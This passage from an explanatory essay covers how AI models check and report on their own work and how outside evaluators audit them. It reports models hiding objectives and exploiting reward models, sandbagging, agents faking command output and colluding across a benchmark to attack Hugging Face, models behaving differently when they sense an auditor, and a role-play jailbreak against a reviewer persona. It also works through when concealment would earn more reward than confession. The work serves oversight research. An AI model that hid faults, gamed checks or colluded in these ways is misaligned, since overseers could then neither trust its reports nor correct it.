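|---|---|---|
| The test model, simply asked | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
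| Adapter trained on the test model's responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Masked adapter, ordinary Llama's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Masked adapter, the test model's responses | 96.6% | 78.0% |

The adapter raised the share of bad responses that the model reported from zero to nearly all. The researchers had left reward exploitation and related topics out of the training data drawn from the test model, so the adapter didn't need examples of the fault to do this. Many reviews also identified the specific flaw. In one, the model wrote that it had included a population figure because its reward model favored them. Even with no earlier conversation to review, the honest persona could list some of its habits, such as asking German-speaking users for tips.

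The gap between 96.6% and 46.1% is less clear evidence that the test model can access its internal states, because the ordinary Llama lacked both the test model's knowledge of the flaws and any training as a reviewer. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary Llama the same adapter training and have it review the same responses. The specific explanations are stronger evidence, because practice at reviewing would not teach a model about an invented flaw it had never encountered.

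That knowledge appears to come more from the weights than from the activations that produced the answer. In the unmasked versions, the adapter is on while the model reprocesses the whole conversation, so the activations differ slightly from the original ones. The masked versions use the exact original activations and did worse overall. Dietz and colleagues suggest this is because the mask prevents the adapter from learning to amplify signs of misbehavior in the earlier text.

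The figures are also limited because the researchers trained each configuration only once and reported the best of two to four instructions for each. In practice, bad responses would probably be much rarer than in the test. If 100 responses in 10,000 were bad, the best adapter would catch about 97 of them and wrongly fail about 465 good ones, so only about one in six of the responses it failed would be bad. It would still find twice as many bad responses as the ordinary Llama, but people would have many reviews to read.

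In tests on smaller models, the honest persona generalised well to most kinds of misbehavior outside its training, but it was very bad at reporting invented statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues think a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. If so, the model has no hidden knowledge to reveal. Most of OpenAI's missed confessions seem to have arisen in the same way.

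### When the labels are wrong in one direction

Both methods rely on another model, the labeller, to decide which reports are honest. Dietz and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to predict what the labeller would say about its answer instead of reporting what it knows. This risk depends on what kind of mistakes the labeller makes.

Suppose a judge assesses reports on 1,000 answers and reaches the wrong conclusion about 20 of them at random. A model that always tells the truth will agree with the judge on the other 980. Training still favors telling the truth, because the mistakes are unpredictable and no other strategy can be expected to agree with the judge more often.

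Now suppose the 20 mistakes all concern one kind of fault, which the judge always marks as harmless. The truthful model again agrees with the judge 980 times, but a model that gives the judge's verdict every time agrees 1,000 times. Training now favors the second model, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. The two models differ only on the faults the judge misses, which are the ones an overseer most needs reported.

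OpenAI replies that a confession can change what the judge believes. The judge rewards explanations backed by evidence, and a true account of a fault is usually easier to produce than a false story that stays consistent under examination. To hide a fault safely, the model would also need to know which faults the judge overlooks. If it isn't sure, an admission with proof is the safer choice. OpenAI calls this a key assumption and says its experiments are initial evidence for it.

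The assumption is most plausible for blatant cheating, such as a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. It is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose a model has slightly distorted a measurement over hundreds of steps. The judge would notice this on its own only 1% of the time, and would follow and accept an honest explanation 95% of the time. Silence would then succeed 99% of the time and honesty 95%, so the model would earn more reward on average by staying silent. This may get worse with more capable models, which can predict the judge more accurately and commit faults that are harder to explain.

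Dietz and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving the labeller, Claude, information that isn't in the response. Claude was given the responses to both sets of instructions, so it could tell whether the tempting instructions had changed the model's behavior. They also tried to measure how much the honest persona relies on surface clues by switching the background instructions, so that responses written under neutral instructions appeared with tempting ones and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a version of Google's Gemma trained and tested on its own responses, and by 4.5 points for another version trained and tested on responses by Qwen.

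Gemma could not have any memory of the intentions behind Qwen's responses, so the researchers attribute the 4.5 points to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 to a model's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call the split approximate. The two versions differed in their training data as well as in whose responses they judged, so the calculation is better evidence that both influences exist than of their relative size.

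Another way to avoid a biased judge is to train on faults that can be identified without one. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trains a model to admit wrong answers to factual questions, then interrogates it about hidden objectives. The interrogations detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model, and recovered 28–100% of their details.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this training made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less accurate. The training conversations contained wrong answers that the model would never have given, and it learned to give such answers as well as to admit them. After training, it got 48% of held-out questions wrong, all of which it had originally answered correctly. When the researchers used the model's own mistakes instead, the error rate was 11%.

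But honesty about its own mistakes hardly transferred to other situations. In one test, the researchers presented an answer as the model's own, told the model to conceal any error, and then asked whether the answer was true. They subtracted its confession rate for right answers from its rate for wrong ones. The difference was 48 points after training on mistakes that weren't its own, but only 5 points after training on its own mistakes, which was no better than the untrained model. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations, and both failed.

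These results come from one model and mostly from single runs, but they count against a natural argument for joint training, that a self-verifier should learn most from its own generator's mistakes. They also strengthen the case for putting the reviewer in a removable adapter. If the adapter is turned off whenever the model answers, the reviewer doesn't need to be good at generating answers.

### A model with a goal it wants to keep

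The hardest case for self-reporting is a model that has an unintended goal and hides it because people would remove the goal if they knew about it. Experiments so far provide little evidence about this case. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits, and that some training in concealment seems to make a model lose awareness of what it is hiding.

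The auditing replica illustrates how a built model can differ from a strategic one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute asked the replica a series of yes-or-no questions. The true answer to 11 of them was incriminating, and the replica answered three of those truthfully. It also falsely said that it had a secret objective to take over the world. The ordinary Llama, which had nothing to hide, claimed to have a hidden objective too. General admissions from such models are weak evidence, but researchers could check details such as the population figures and the tips in German against the training.

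Cooney and colleagues argue that many test models may not be lying, because a model lies only if it believes something other than what it says, and training can produce a false denial without such a belief. They built new test models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested several lie detectors on them. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had been told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the new ones, where 0.50 is chance. A verifier with access to a model's internal states may therefore still be unable to tell that the model is lying.

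Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter on hundreds of models with planted habits, so that each would describe its own. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. But it never reported the goal behind them all, which was to maximise its reward model's scores. Models with the adapter also tended to report habits they did not have. A list of habits would help an investigator, who would still have to work out their cause.

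Planted habits also make the tests simpler than real cases, as Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that other people had adapted for various purposes and measured how the changes had affected the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests. Adapters trained to report these shifts also worked on models and safety categories not included in their training. This brings self-reporting closer to faults that nobody intended, but becoming less cautious doesn't give a model an incentive to hide the change.

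A strategic model would have options that the test models lacked. It might confess honestly when it thought it was in training and stop once it was in use. Dietz and colleagues hope that a model which fakes good behavior to protect its goals would not also do so in a separate persona, but they have not tested this. The model could also write its answer to manipulate the honest persona reviewing it. An automated attacker that tried to manipulate this persona directly succeeded after about four attempts on average, usually with a role-play about hypnosis. Adding one sentence to the instruction protected one model through 50 attempts, but none of the wordings tried protected the other.

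Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem facing better tests. To show that a test model believes what it denies, researchers must find a setting in which it reveals that belief. They can therefore study only models whose lies are detectable in at least one setting.

This affects what people can conclude from a clean report. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a response serves a hidden goal, and the honest persona passes it. If the persona would catch 96.6% of such responses, as in the auditing test, the chance falls to about 0.4%. If a strategic model could hold the catch rate to 10%, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. Nobody has measured the catch rate for a model that conceals a goal of its own. In either case, a specific admission is more useful than a clean report, because investigators can look for evidence of the fault instead of relying on the model's word.

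## What outside evaluators add, and what they depend on

When a model checks its own work, the checks cover the questions its developer thought to ask. The developer also sets the rewards, runs the final tests and decides who sees the results. Even if the developer rewards the model only for accurate verdicts, the developer may still make more money when the product passes. An outside evaluator can investigate questions the developer would rather avoid, publish findings the developer dislikes, and be paid the same whether or not the model passes.

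Evaluators have these advantages only if the terms of their work protect them, which is why IEEE's standard calls for managerial and financial independence. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators that are not owned or governed by an AI company, do no other significant business with AI companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want companies to bring in several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

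Fewer outside evaluators can stop a release than can publish a warning. Their findings can stop one only if the company has bound itself to act on them or a regulator has the legal authority to intervene. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warns that evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

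### Ten papers that share an assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute describe how a safety assessment can mislead everyone involved without anyone lying. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not themselves scheming.

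In one example, AI agents write ten papers, each providing some evidence that the next model is safe. The results would be reassuring if they were independent. But if all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start with a 20% probability that the model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then

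$$\frac{0.2\,(0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1)}{0.2\,(0.9\times0.5^{10}+0.1)+0.8}\approx0.025,$$

or about 1 in 41. The risk is a hundred times greater, although no paper reports a false result. More papers of the same kind would hardly help, because the chance that the theory is wrong keeps the probability above 2.4%.

Errors in evidence from related models are correlated, partly because the models share weights and training data and partly because the evidence relies on the same methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues add that human reviewers share biases too, so hiring more of them doesn't make the evidence independent. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments corrected them. A similar mistake about whether an AI system is safe might not be corrected in time, because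 people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

Training may also make the remaining errors harder for people to see. If agents learn from human approval, their mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Other mistakes may be so unlike human ones that nobody looks for them. An agent might, for example, name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but they would then have to trust its choice.

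Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how strongly the errors in such research are correlated. But models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes on mathematics and factual claims, so anyone who wants to count their research as independent has to show that it is. By this argument, an outside evaluator helps most by bringing a different method or theory, and adds much less as another reader with the same training as the first.

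### Two readings of one risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether misalignment in the company's models could cause a catastrophe. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report includes Claude's review of this assessment, which covers the model family Claude belongs to.

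METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

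Both sides would have given the same verdict if asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", but their reasons lead to different expectations about the next model. Limited capabilities stop being a reason for confidence as models improve, while good training and monitoring might protect people for longer. An overseer that returns only a verdict would have hidden this disagreement.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. Still, they could test Anthropic's reasoning only against evidence that Anthropic had chosen to write down.

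METR's access soon improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to get nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). In November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold the company uses as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

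Even with better access, METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied this review, because it might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain how far they depended on the missing evidence. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement of that evidence instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but other experts can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

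### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Outside organisations may also depend on a developer's models to do their work. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began leaving messages in a shared software store. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

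*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to finish them.

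The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large teams of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read a small number of extracts that the agents had selected. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest on an internal OpenAI model. METR was a separate organisation with its own staff, but its main tool was a model made by the developer under investigation, and that model was one of those involved in the attack. Ghanem's warning about separate organisations that use the same model applies here almost exactly.

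The investigators checked extracts against the original transcripts where they could. To see whether their data was complete, they drew 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. From this they concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also tested their method of reconstructing times against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

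These checks work well for questions with a definite answer, such as who wrote a message, but less well for judgements about motives. Extracts were often hard to understand without the surrounding text, and the analysis agents' reports were also hard to follow. One of these agents left a lot of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of the agents under investigation had faked the output of their own commands, and an automated search for this found 96 cases but missed others.

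GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too critical, since the other agents had approved the submission.

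METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. It also judged that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But no group of people could have covered the material in the time available. The findings about the size and sequence of the attack are therefore stronger than those about what the agents intended.

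OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the dates that METR could examine, and METR agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators could not query the internal model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, it provided nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of them duplicates, and the investigators substantially revised their account.

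METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge in their report that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. So even an evaluator that earns nothing by approving a model may have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

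### Access on the developer's terms

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that external evaluators need to work inside the company long before a model is finished. Until recently, they often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on things that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

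Apollo Research acknowledges on its website that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn. But an outside group can specialise in detecting scheming and apply what it learns at one company to the next. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with the same access as its employees.

The first agreements are narrower than this. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models itself, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI limits what they can see, but Apollo may explain those limits publicly.

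Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire at the same time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

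Closer access can weaken the independence that makes an outsider useful. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents without guidance are as useless as none. But auditors who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

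In the United States, companies' commitments to outside evaluation are voluntary. According to Apollo Research, leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill commitments it made under the White House Accord, though Mowshowitz notes that nobody forced it to sign them. Krywko reports that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves.

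Auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what a company must show them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has an established method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Unlike an accountant, who can compare a company's books with accepted rules, an AI auditor often has to work out what would count as evidence.

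### What 299 correct outputs show

Auditors' judgments are more reliable when a task has clear right and wrong answers. Auditors can't read every output, but they can check a random sample to find out how far to trust a model that checks all of its own outputs.

Suppose a self-verifier approved 200,000 outputs last month. An auditor picks 299 of them at random, grades each one carefully and finds no mistakes. If 1% of the approved outputs were wrong, the probability of such a clean sample would be

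$$0.99^{299}\approx0.0495.$$

If more than 1% were wrong, it would be lower still. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the approved outputs are wrong. The total hardly matters, so 299 would also be enough for 20 million outputs. To show at the same confidence that the error rate is below some limit ε, a clean sample needs at least

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

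outputs. The number grows quickly as the limit falls.

| Error rate to rule out among approved outputs | Outputs to grade, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single mistake among the 299 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Even if only 0.5% of a verifier's approved outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 299 is just 22%. A developer might be tempted to draw another sample and report the better one. With a true error rate of 1%, a developer who drew 14 samples would have about an even chance of getting at least one with no mistakes. The 95% confidence holds only if someone fixes the sample size in advance, draws the cases without the developer's help and reports every result. An outside auditor with the right to publish can do this.

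A sample with few errors may also reflect the generator's accuracy more than the verifier's. If a generator makes mistakes on only 0.3% of routine tasks, the error rate will stay below 1% even if the verifier approves everything. The same verifier would be useless on hard tasks. To measure what the verifier contributes, auditors must also grade some of the outputs it rejects, and they must sample easy and hard tasks separately.

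Sampling can also show what error rates a verifier's scores correspond to. Suppose a self-verifier scores every output between 0 and 1, and an auditor grades 900 of them, 300 from each of three score ranges. The auditor finds no mistakes among outputs that scored above 0.9, nine among those between 0.7 and 0.9, and 60 among those below 0.7. The error rates are then below 1%, about 3% and about 20%, regardless of how confident the scores seem. A company could accept the top range automatically, send the middle one to a person and discard the rest.

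The graded outputs must stay out of training, because a generator can learn to exploit any score it trains on. Chen and Pan's sparse outside scores are used in training, so a generator can learn to exploit them.

Auditors may want to use a model to grade a much larger sample. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this on transcripts of agents that METR's human reviewers had labeled. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, since researchers had told the agents to sabotage their work and then removed those instructions from the transcripts.

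Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. A model with these error rates would flag 80 of them, along with 495 innocent ones. Only one flag in seven would be right, and 20 cases would escape. The auditor can nevertheless estimate how common sandbagging is. If *f* is the share of transcripts flagged, α the share of innocent transcripts that the model flags and β the share of guilty ones, the estimate is

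$$\hat p=\frac{f-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}=\frac{0.0575-0.05}{0.80-0.05}=0.01.$$

This fits Hall and Thompson's conclusion that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case. When the behavior is rare, the estimate is sensitive to the grader's error rates. If the model actually flagged 5.5% of innocent transcripts, the same 575 flags would imply bad behavior in about 0.3% of transcripts. People therefore have to keep measuring the grader's error rates on cases whose answers they know.

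### What a clean sample can miss

The calculation with 299 outputs assumes that the auditor recognises every mistake. If the auditor recognises only a fraction *r* of them, a clean sample rules out only error rates above 1%/*r*, which is 2% for an auditor who recognises half the mistakes and 10% for one who recognises a tenth. An auditor who never recognises a certain kind of mistake can't learn from the sample how common it is.

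Auditors can estimate *r* by secretly adding known mistakes to the sample, but those may be easier to spot than the generator's own. The mistakes left after a self-verifier's check are the ones it does not detect, and people may miss them for the same reasons. More grading by the same people would not help. An auditor needs the generator's search log to catch the story copied from an obscure book, and may need a better mathematician or a proof checker to catch a subtle error in a proof.

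A clean sample also applies only to the models that produced and approved the outputs. Joint training changes both models with every update, so a developer who updates weekly would need a new sample each week, or 15,548 graded outputs a year. At 20 minutes each, that is full-time work for about three people. A large company can afford this, but keeping the limit at 0.1% would cost ten times as much. The work also increases if users bring new kinds of tasks, because earlier samples don't cover them.

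Random sampling is least useful when a model does harm in only a few outputs, at moments it chooses. Suppose a model produces 10 million outputs and sabotages five of them, when sabotage would do the most damage. The audit's conclusion that the error rate is below 1% would be true, but the chance that a sample of 299 includes even one of the five is about 1 in 6,700. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to grade about 4.5 million outputs and recognise any sabotage among them.

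A model might also behave better when there are signs that an auditor is present. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab. Older models' reasoning sometimes mentioned recognising the user, while newer models' reasoning did not.

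Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Auditors can do this by drawing from records of ordinary use, if the developer gives them all of those records. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help people anticipate problems that haven't happened yet. For rare and serious harm, auditors would do better to examine every action of the most dangerous kinds, such as changes to security settings or to the code that trains the next model. They would also need to create situations in which a model has something to gain by misbehaving. The ExploitGym agents began to cooperate on cheating when they faced impossible tasks and found a way to communicate, and few people would have thought to test for that combination.
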